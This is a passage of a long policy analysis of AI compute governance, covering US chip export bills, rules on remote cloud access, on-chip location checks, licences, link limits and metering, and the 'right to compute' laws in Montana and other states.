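- The basic checks, and a rule requiring reports of suspected diversion or tampering, would be due within one year of enactment.
- An assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due within two years.
- If the department found any of them appropriate, it would have up to two more years to require them.

If the bill becomes law this month, the basic checks might not start until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not start until the end of 2030. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic checks and required the department to adopt suitable stronger mechanisms, which the March text only permits.

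Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits. Inspections every six months would qualify even if the owner knew the dates in advance and had time to move chips in or out. The criticism is fair, but the text does not rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them when it writes the rules. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. It would also provide part of the register that Scher and colleagues propose.

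**The MATCH Act** would restrict China's access to the machines that make chips. Despite existing controls, China can still buy some of them from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Under the bill, American officials would first ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. If those talks failed, the administration would apply American controls to the foreign companies. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed this to a requirement for American permission. Since the machines need maintenance, the government could still put pressure on Chinese factories by refusing permission.

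This bill is important to the case. If China can import enough equipment to make its own AI chips, a ban on finished chips delays it by only a few years.

### Rented computing

A Chinese company that cannot import restricted chips may be able to rent them in another country. The Commerce Department had long told cloud companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

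A new rule changed this on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the site will give certain foreign customers access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the threshold. The rule also applies to chips already in place if the operator later starts serving such customers above the threshold.

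The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their rated speed, that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. The rule therefore limits Chinese access to very large clusters but still allows serious work below the threshold. It exempts systems that recommend products or content to users. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

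Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the department considers diversion more likely there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, which applies only if the exporter reports the transaction. The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

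The department may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote computing. That bill would extend the department's authority to remote access, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. It is not among the three bills in the defence package, but the AI OVERWATCH Act has its own provisions against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

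### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

Export controls cost American and allied companies money. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, although it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. European leaders have urged Washington to drop the measures affecting Dutch and Japanese companies, which would bear much of the cost of a US policy. China also complained in July, when lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

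Supporters of controls can accept lost revenue in exchange for security, but they have more trouble answering the claim that controls help Chinese chipmakers. Huang argues for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw merit in this. If Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has more reason to buy from Huawei, whose engineers then gain money and experience. Chinese programmers would also write more software for Huawei's chips, making it harder for Nvidia to win them back.

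In *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), Khalid cites a US-China Business Council survey of its members on delays in getting export licences for China. Among companies with delayed products, 82% said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. This suggests that licensing delays in general may send business to foreign suppliers, but it is weak evidence on AI chips because the survey covered many kinds of goods and the companies have an interest in faster approvals.

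More sales of American chips could slow Huawei by taking business from it, if it has spare factory capacity but too few customers. If it already sells everything it can make, imports would only add to China's total. Huawei's output is small beside the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications, which suggests a shortage of supply, so it probably has few chips to spare for buyers in Malaysia or Brazil who turn away from American suppliers. Both judgements could change as Chinese factories grow, which gives supporters of controls a strong reason to restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

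Mast's own amendment would require the government to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make chips if it could buy American ones. The temporary ban would begin before the government had made that determination.

### Why American owners remain free

Each of these measures applies when a chip leaves the United States or changes hands abroad, or when an overseas data centre serves a restricted customer. An American firm with 200 H100s in the United States could keep them unregistered, buy thousands more and train any model it liked.

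Supporters of the controls regard American computing as an advantage over China, so rules that slowed American companies would weaken the side they want to win. Some of their proposals would help domestic buyers. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia lobbied Congress to remove from last year's defence bill, would have let American companies buy AI chips before China could. Mast's June amendment would exempt approved American companies from some licences when they put chips in their own data centres abroad, if they kept at least half of their computing at home and passed annual checks.

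People who mainly fear surveillance at home may find export controls much easier to accept than a national register. But for people who fear superintelligence itself, export controls miss most of the danger, because most AI computing capacity is in the United States and the controls don't limit what its owners may build.

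## The case for building limits into chips

MIRI's draft agreement would send inspectors into data centres, and investigators enforcing US export controls have to trace chips through resellers and trade records. Some engineers and policy researchers think the chips could do part of this work. Officials would have less need to visit a chip that can confirm which country it is in, and less reason to ask what its owner is doing if the chip can't take part in a huge training run.

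How much surveillance this would avoid depends on the mechanism. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a location check built into the chip spares the owner an inspection and may reveal only the chip's approximate location. A meter reveals more to officials because it records how much the owner computes. An expiring licence may reveal almost nothing about the owner, but it gives someone the power to stop the machine.

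### Timing a chip's replies

The best-developed idea is to work out where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and returns the signed number. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and records how long the exchange took. Nobody can predict the number, so the chip cannot send its answer early.

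Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Over a straight fibre, the reply would take 3 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip takes time to sign its reply, so the server might measure 10 milliseconds. The official then knows only that the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. It could be in Malaysia or Sumatra but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

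Extra delay makes the result less precise. A reply that took 30 milliseconds would put the chip within 3,000 km, a circle that includes part of southern China, so the check could not show whether the chip was in China. But delay cannot make a distant chip seem nearer, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. Some radio links are faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 10 milliseconds allows only 1,500 km. Officials can repeat the test, keep the fastest reply and compare the circles around several servers.

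The think tank IAPS concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that chipmakers could soon add a location check through software alone, for less than $1 million over several years. The method is less precise than GPS but harder to fool. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes a start-up that located an H100 to within 500 km by sending messages between the chip and Google's data centres. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two nearby sites on either side of a border.

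### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Their report compares in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three ways to locate chips automatically: GPS, clues from the network a chip connects to, and signal timing. They think a useful method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and they found that only in-person inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

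The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed, inspections and signal timing. In every scenario, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. But this comparison measures value for money, and a cheap method can do well on that measure while still missing many smuggled chips.

Feldgoise says signal timing has serious limitations and should produce leads that investigators follow up with inspections. He expects it to raise smugglers' costs but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter. The report recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

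A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. Officials would need the cloud company's customer records to tell the difference, which would bring back some of the surveillance that on-chip controls were meant to avoid.

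### Licences that run out

A second mechanism makes a chip's right to work expire. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, describes designs that work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer fixes the licensing authority's public key in the chip. With it the chip can recognise a genuine licence but cannot write one.
2. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the authority.
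3. If the authority agrees to a renewal, it signs a licence containing that number, so the owner cannot use the licence twice.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance of time or computing work.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

In one version, from the research organisation RAND, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. The firm with 200 H100s would then have the equivalent of two. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training at half the rated speed would take the firm about 64 years instead of just under eight months.

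Under such a scheme the authority would only have to withhold a smuggled chip's next licence. It would not have to find the chip or send it a shutdown signal. But it would need some reason to think the chip had been smuggled, which is why some proposals combine licences with location checks. Kellerman quotes a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which a chip that moved to an unauthorised area could switch itself off or limit its own functions.

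Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, supports the idea in Congress. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He now plans a bill for next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

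### Limits on links between chips

Training needs faster links between chips than inference does, because each group of chips works on part of the job and the groups then combine their adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of adjustments, stored at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. In inference, a user's question and the model's answer may be only a few kilobytes.

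A link limit uses this difference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside. The group could run a model and send its answers to users but could not efficiently join other groups in a larger training run. Officials would need physical access to confirm that the limit was in place, but they would not need to see the owner's code or data.

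Ansari describes a proposal to keep traffic between chips below one gigabyte per second outside an approved group. At that speed, a single connection would take more than three minutes to transfer the 200 gigabytes, and training repeats the exchange many thousands of times.

The link limit does not restrict training inside the group. At half their rated speed, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, in about three months. They could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in a year. A link limit therefore suits a government worried about the very largest models better than one that wants to enforce MIRI's threshold, unless the groups are much smaller.

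New training methods also need less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Leading models are far larger, and it is unclear whether these methods will work at that scale. If they do, a limit that works today will have to become tighter, and at some point it will interfere with ordinary scientific computing. Ansari found no study that identifies that point.

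### Metering the work done

The fourth mechanism counts a chip's calculations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic on its links. In a metering system, the chip would sign its totals and report them at intervals, and an authority would compare the reports with the owner's declarations. *Building the Pause Button* proposes a stricter version, in which the chip would stop when it reached a fixed total.

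Ansari sets out three ways to build one. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters, but engineers designed those to find faults, and owners can reach them through the chip's firmware. Another design scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors apiece, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that proper protection would require more. The third option puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the chip, to monitor everything that goes in and out. That is easier to protect, but nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip.

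A count of operations doesn't show what they were for. An H100 that answers users' questions all year at half its rated speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations, so 32 of them reach 10²⁴ in a year without training anything. A simple cap would shut down that business along with a forbidden training run. To tell them apart, the authority would need to know which chips worked together and on what, and the more it learns, the less privacy the owner has. Ansari considers this tension between privacy and verification fundamental. Cryptographic methods could reduce what an owner has to reveal, but they are not ready for large training runs.

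### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" look possible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Several mechanisms get two ratings because they have an easy version and a stronger one.

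| Mechanism | Easier version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Near-term (software) | Requires R&D (built into hardware) |
| Expiring licence | Near-term (uses existing security features) | Requires R&D (able to withstand a hostile state) |
| Link limit | Near-term (limits on equipment around the chips) | Speculative (inside the chip) |
| Metering | None rated | Requires R&D |

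None of the mechanisms in the table counts as deployable today, though physical inspection does. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as metering and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature. The ratings date from April 2026 and follow the more cautious source where experts disagreed. The rating for location checks already looks a little pessimistic, because some Nvidia customers now use location-checking software.

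### What Nvidia says it can do

Nvidia has changed its position considerably. The senators and representatives who introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 said the technology for checking chips' locations already existed. That year Nvidia told congressional staff that it did not exist and that smugglers could easily fool any tracking system, according to former staff members cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a summary of Semafor's reporting.

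By December 2025 Nvidia had built a location feature for its chips and was demonstrating it privately. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as optional software that estimates a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced the software that month as Fleet Intelligence and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

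In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. In another letter, trade associations argued that companies should first validate the technology at global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The group adds that prototypes already work on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop".

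Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only source for these discussions, but his account fits with the product Nvidia was already offering.

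On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery and that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is well under 1% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the main designers had shipped by the end of 2025.

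The software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. The software depends on the customer's cooperation, so it would be least likely to help in a case like that.

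Chips can report roughly where they are, but the industry has a point when it calls the method untested, because nobody has tried it on millions of chips whose owners may want to deceive the server. Nvidia also questions the need for it. In October it said the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity. That counts only discovered smuggling, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is meant to include undiscovered smuggling too.

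### Security holes

Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers". A feature that lets an authority stop a chip might let a criminal or an enemy stop it too, and if millions of chips share the feature, one flaw could affect them all. The company's lobbyists say location tracking would also create weaknesses.

Supporters reply that a location check gives no one control over the chip. Data-centre chips already report their temperature and power use, and the CAIS Action Fund says adding location to those reports would need only a small technical change. Even the strictest method allowed under the Chip Security Act would show where a chip was but could not disable it. This is a good answer for location checks, provided their designers keep the software separate from anything that controls the chip. It does not apply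 to Foster's planned licences, which are meant to stop chips from working.

Owners may also attack the mechanism, and physical access to a chip lets them defeat some of these controls. Ansari argues that the controls can still be useful if cheating costs more than obeying the rules, or if it leaves traces that inspectors can find later. The IAEA's seals, for example, show that someone has opened a container even if they could not prevent it. A state's laboratory might overcome the protection on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be very expensive. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it would have to work on a far larger scale to be useful.

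### Foreign buyers and the power to switch chips off

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues with the H20 chip. It said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied building in any backdoor. The regulator made its accusation before any law required tracking or shutdown features, so leaving them out would not necessarily win China's trust.

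American allies have similar worries. Kellerman compares on-chip controls to the F-35, an American fighter plane flown by several European air forces. The plane depends on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence, which Washington could withhold, although it has no secret kill switch. Kellerman argues that the United States would gain enormous power over a country if it could also shut down that country's AI chips. European governments would then have another reason to look for chips elsewhere, although they have few alternatives for now.

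Ansari sees remote shutdown as more a political problem than a technical one, and rates its political feasibility as speculative. Even the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of their governments, cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Within a country, an official who controls the licences could also cut off a critic or a small competitor of a favoured company, and the machines might stop before their owner had time to go to court.

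One possible safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Petrie and colleagues, whose designs Ansari reviews, suggest that licences could require approval from all or most of a group of governments. Nobody has built such a system or decided what would happen if a government failed to answer.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a shutdown system that nobody could aim at a particular user. In *d/acc* (2025), he favours technology that defends people without concentrating power, and his first choice of regulation is to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

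In Buterin's scheme, every new industrial AI chip would come with a small security chip that needs weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any signature were missing, the AI chip would stop. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies could not keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and he thinks people would resist any attempt to extend the system to laptops because going online every week would be a nuisance.

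This design addresses the fear of selective punishment better than an ordinary licence does. A government could not use it to silence a critic or to exempt its own army. The signing bodies would also learn nothing about what anyone was computing. But the design would be useless against smugglers, because smuggled chips in Shanghai would receive the same signatures as chips in Texas.

Buterin's scheme would also give each of the three bodies a veto over most of the world's AI. The chips would stop unless all three agreed to let them continue, whereas MIRI's council could act only if both its governments agreed. A body that wanted concessions could threaten to withhold its signature, although its own country or members would suffer too. Hospitals and researchers who relied on industrial chips would also lose them. Ansari doesn't discuss the scheme but classes a related idea, requiring several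 parties to sign before a training run, as speculative.

Buterin admits that his plan is a stopgap. He expects that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

### Chips already in use

Features built into new chips don't affect older ones. Nvidia planned to offer its location software first on Blackwell chips, while it looked for ways to support two earlier generations, Ampere and Hopper, the second of which includes the H100. Software updates could add location checks to many existing chips, but secure licences and meters are harder to add because they depend on parts that most of those chips don't have.

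Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Someone would have to find and visit every chip to attach it, so a policy intended to reduce inspections would begin with a very large number of them.

Growth would eventually make the old chips less important. If every new industrial chip carried Buterin's security chip and world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the unprotected chips would fall below 10% of total capacity after about two and a half years and below 1% after nearly five, when a shutdown could first achieve the upper end of his range.

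Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would first need between 18 months and four years to develop the hardware, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies had begun in April 2026, the system would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. Such a requirement is practical now because so few companies make advanced AI chips. If Huawei and its suppliers have a much larger share of the market by then, the United States and its allies will need China's agreement to impose it.

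## The case for leaving computing free

Some Americans think the government should not decide who may own AI chips or how many. Most of the groups promoting this view are libertarian or favour free markets. They call the principle a "right to compute", meaning that people may own and use computers for any lawful purpose unless the state can show a very strong reason to stop them. Montana made this right law in April 2025.

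The movement grew out of opposition to laws on AI models. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* describes an early campaigner named Cobb, who had moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, an effort to settle libertarians there. Cobb was worried by California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. The movement's principle applies even more directly to registers and production caps, which restrict the machines themselves. Its supporters rely on four arguments, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

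### Computing as speech and property

Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, compare computing power to the printing press and the personal computer, tools that Americans have assumed they could own without asking permission. Both work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for freedom to develop new technologies. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), an essay by Barkley, describes a computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus and the slide rule. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) concludes that computing deserves the same legal protection as older forms of property and expression.

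A government that licenses printing presses can control what people publish, even if the licences set no rules about content. Similarly, a ban on powerful home computers would affect people who use AI models to write or analyse documents. They could rent computing power instead, but a cloud company can close their accounts.

The argument is weaker against a register of computing clusters. Owners who must declare a cluster can still choose what to compute on it, and people register cars, aircraft and land without losing them. Tighter controls interfere more with property. Consolidation could force the firm with 200 H100s to keep them in someone else's building, and a production cap might prevent it from buying them at all. Whether a government must pay for chips it seizes is a separate legal question.

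Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. MIRI's draft would not cover that server, because it applies only above 16 H100s. Barkley and Chinault accept that SB 1047 also targeted only the largest developers, but they think it would have made lower thresholds easier to introduce later.

This worry has a technical basis. If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's researchers assume, a job that needs 16 H100s today will need only one in about two and a half years. A government that wanted its threshold to keep covering equally dangerous jobs would have to keep lowering it, eventually to the level of the family's server. MIRI objects to monitoring home computers, but a future government could do it anyway.

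### Power in fewer hands

Barkley's essay for the James Madison Institute warns that rules based on computing power let agencies decide who may use it and on what terms. He exaggerates in one example, saying that the British government requires identification before people can go online. The law at the time required age checks only for pornography and certain other content. His general concern about official discretion is more serious than this example.

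If a government kept a register of every large computing cluster and gathered most of them in a few monitored data centres, officials would know which universities, news organisations and political consultancies had their own computing. If the chips also needed licences, an official could delay a critic's renewal. The people who set up the system might never do this, but their successors would have the same power.

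Private companies could gain power too. Barkley and Chinault fear that limits on computing would force people to rely entirely on large cloud providers, and some proposed controls, such as Barnett's, would push small buyers toward those providers. Five companies already hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so they would probably get much of the extra business.

Compliance costs could have a similar effect. Morabito (2026) argues in *State AI Policy Toolkit* that mandatory risk assessments make small firms divert money from competing with the technology giants. The toolkit comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a membership organisation of state legislators that drafts model bills. Morabito is discussing rules for AI in fields such as health care and insurance, and gives no figures for the burden. However, a fixed reporting cost takes a larger share of a small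 firm's budget.

Supporters of controls reply that chips gathered in monitored buildings would stay privately owned. This is only partly reassuring, because owners would depend on the building's operator and the inspectors for access to their own machines.

The stronger reply from supporters of controls is that AI without controls would concentrate power far more than a register would, especially if a few people in one company controlled an obedient superintelligence, as MIRI's researchers fear. Ownership of AI computing is already highly concentrated, without superintelligence or a register. A legal right to buy chips is little help to people who can't afford them. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' fears that these laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and local governments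 to regulate AI projects.

This shows that leaving computing alone is dangerous, but it doesn't show that state control would be safer. A government could build the obedient superintelligence itself, and it could use a register to find out who had the means to compete. Much therefore depends on how the controls are designed. A register limited to clusters of several thousand chips would mostly cover large companies and public laboratories, where computing power is already concentrated, and leave small owners alone. Compulsory consolidation and remote licences are harder to defend because they give someone control over the machines as well as information about them.

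### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

Morabito urges legislators to base AI rules on facts rather than "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives". He weighs these fears against a 2023 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to global corporate profits. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says expansive AI regulation would slow technical progress and widen the gap between people with and without access to advanced tools. Barkley and Chinault think licensing based on computing thresholds could make it illegal for universities and independent researchers to train advanced models without government approval.

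The burdens are more certain under some policies than others. A halt or a production cap would certainly burden science. Consolidation would too, because a hospital laboratory with more than 16 H100s would have to move them even if MIRI's draft left its research legal.

Registration alone might cost very little, because a firm with millions of dollars' worth of chips presumably keeps an inventory already. Morabito does not estimate the cost, and neither do Barkley and Chinault.

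The benefits of leaving AI alone are also uncertain, since the $4.4 trillion is a forecast. Some supporters of the right to compute also recognize the danger. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some applications of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. In February 2026 Morabito wrote that human oversight and direction of AI would remain essential for the foreseeable future, but Amodei's September warning about AI helping to build its successors already casts doubt on that.

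### Punishing acts instead of controlling machines

"We already have laws against doing bad things," Cobb told Pluribus News. Barkley and Chinault point out that using Google Maps does not excuse a driver who breaks a traffic law. ALEC's model bills on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, take this approach by punishing people who possess or distribute abusive images while leaving the general-purpose software legal. Barkley also argues that laws against harmful conduct remain useful longer than technical mandates, which is a fair criticism of thresholds that need constant revision.

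Punishment works best when someone deliberately causes a limited harm and the police can catch them. A court can jail a fraudster and order repayment, and the sentence may deter others. Punishment is much less useful against the disaster MIRI fears, which a developer might cause by accident and which could leave nobody alive to hold a trial or receive compensation. Even a smaller disaster could do far more damage than the developer could pay for. For much the same reasons, governments regulate explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone gets hurt.

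AI chips have many more lawful uses than explosives, so a government should need a better reason to restrict them. But the line between regulating acts and regulating machines is not always clear. A legislature could make it a crime to train a model above a certain size, which would punish an act, but officials might still need a register of machines to find out who was committing it.

### Facts, values and the burden of proof

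Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could measure how much time a small firm spends on registration, or test what 20 chips can do as algorithms improve. They could also study how often officials have misused registers of other property. The likelihood of a catastrophe is a factual question too, but nobody can measure it directly.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a register reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point and raised the chance of serious political abuse by five. People would disagree about whether to accept that exchange because they weigh survival and political freedom differently.

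People also disagree about what the government should do while the facts are uncertain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, thinks innovators should be "innocent until proven guilty", as quoted in the institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. That rule is sensible when a regulator can wait for the first injuries and then act, but dangerous if the first injury might be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to act afterward. But a government that could act on any imaginable catastrophe would have an excuse to restrict almost any powerful tool.

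### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's act puts the burden of proof on the government. Any restriction on privately owning or lawfully using computational resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that processes information, so AI chips qualify.

Most American business regulation only has to be a reasonable way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Montana's wording comes from strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply, which they normally reserve for laws that burden fundamental rights or treat people differently by race. Americans for Prosperity understates the test when it describes the act as making the government prove a "legitimate interest".

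The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
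- preventing or stopping nuisances caused by data-centre buildings and equipment.

The list is open, so a court could recognise other interests. An earlier Montana Legislature draft accepted only interests in public health or safety, but legislators dropped those words.

The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The duty begins only after the system is in use. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says the law also requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, but neither is in the enacted text.

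The act applies only to state and local government and does not change federal law. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal or override it. The legislature declared that the right is part of the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution, but courts ultimately decide what the constitution means. The act will probably restrain agencies, counties and cities more than the legislature.

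### Would a register of 20 chips survive?

Suppose a Montana agency orders everyone with 20 or more AI chips to register them, and to switch them off until they do. Twenty H100s would cost about $625,000 at 2025 prices. An owner sues under the act.

The court would first have to decide whether the act covers the rule. The act's definition of government actions includes permits and conditions that restrict the common or intended use of computing equipment, and an order to switch off unregistered chips fits that definition. If the agency only charged a small fine for a late form, it could argue that the owner remained free to use the chips. It could also argue that a register doesn't infringe the rights to property or expression, but the legislature's declaration that both rights include owning and using computers would favour the owner.

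Next, the agency would need a compelling interest. None of the four examples fits a chip register, but preventing a disaster with mass casualties would surely qualify.

The agency would have more trouble proving that its rule was necessary. At half their rated speed, 20 H100s would take about 19 months to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. A Montana register would also leave out every chip in Idaho and Wyoming, and a developer could avoid it by renting computing in another state.

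The rule is not narrowly tailored either. It treats 20 old, slow chips the same as 20 H100s. The agency could have set the limit in H100-equivalents, chosen a much higher number or collected the information from large data centres. Since these alternatives would burden fewer people, the rule would probably fail.

A register of clusters with several thousand H100-equivalents would have a better chance if it kept entries confidential and came with a documented explanation of the risk. The agency would still have to explain what one state's register could achieve. But if the legislature passed the 20-chip rule, it could exempt the rule from the act, and the owner would have to rely on the constitution. If Congress passed it, the act would not protect the owner. Montana's law is therefore a serious obstacle to local controls but a minor one to the national and international controls that advocates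 of a halt want.

### The model bill and other states

ALEC adopted its model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, on 11 August 2025, four months after Montana's governor signed an almost identical act. Morabito says Montana helped inspire the model. ALEC's bill keeps Montana's legal test and four examples but omits the duty to write a policy for critical infrastructure.

Other states have been slower to act. New Hampshire's House killed a proposed constitutional amendment but later supported an ordinary bill, according to Barkley and Chinault. FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* shows that the bill, HB 1124, cleared its committee 15–0 and passed the House by voice vote in March 2026. The Senate voted in May, and the bill ended in "interim study" without becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

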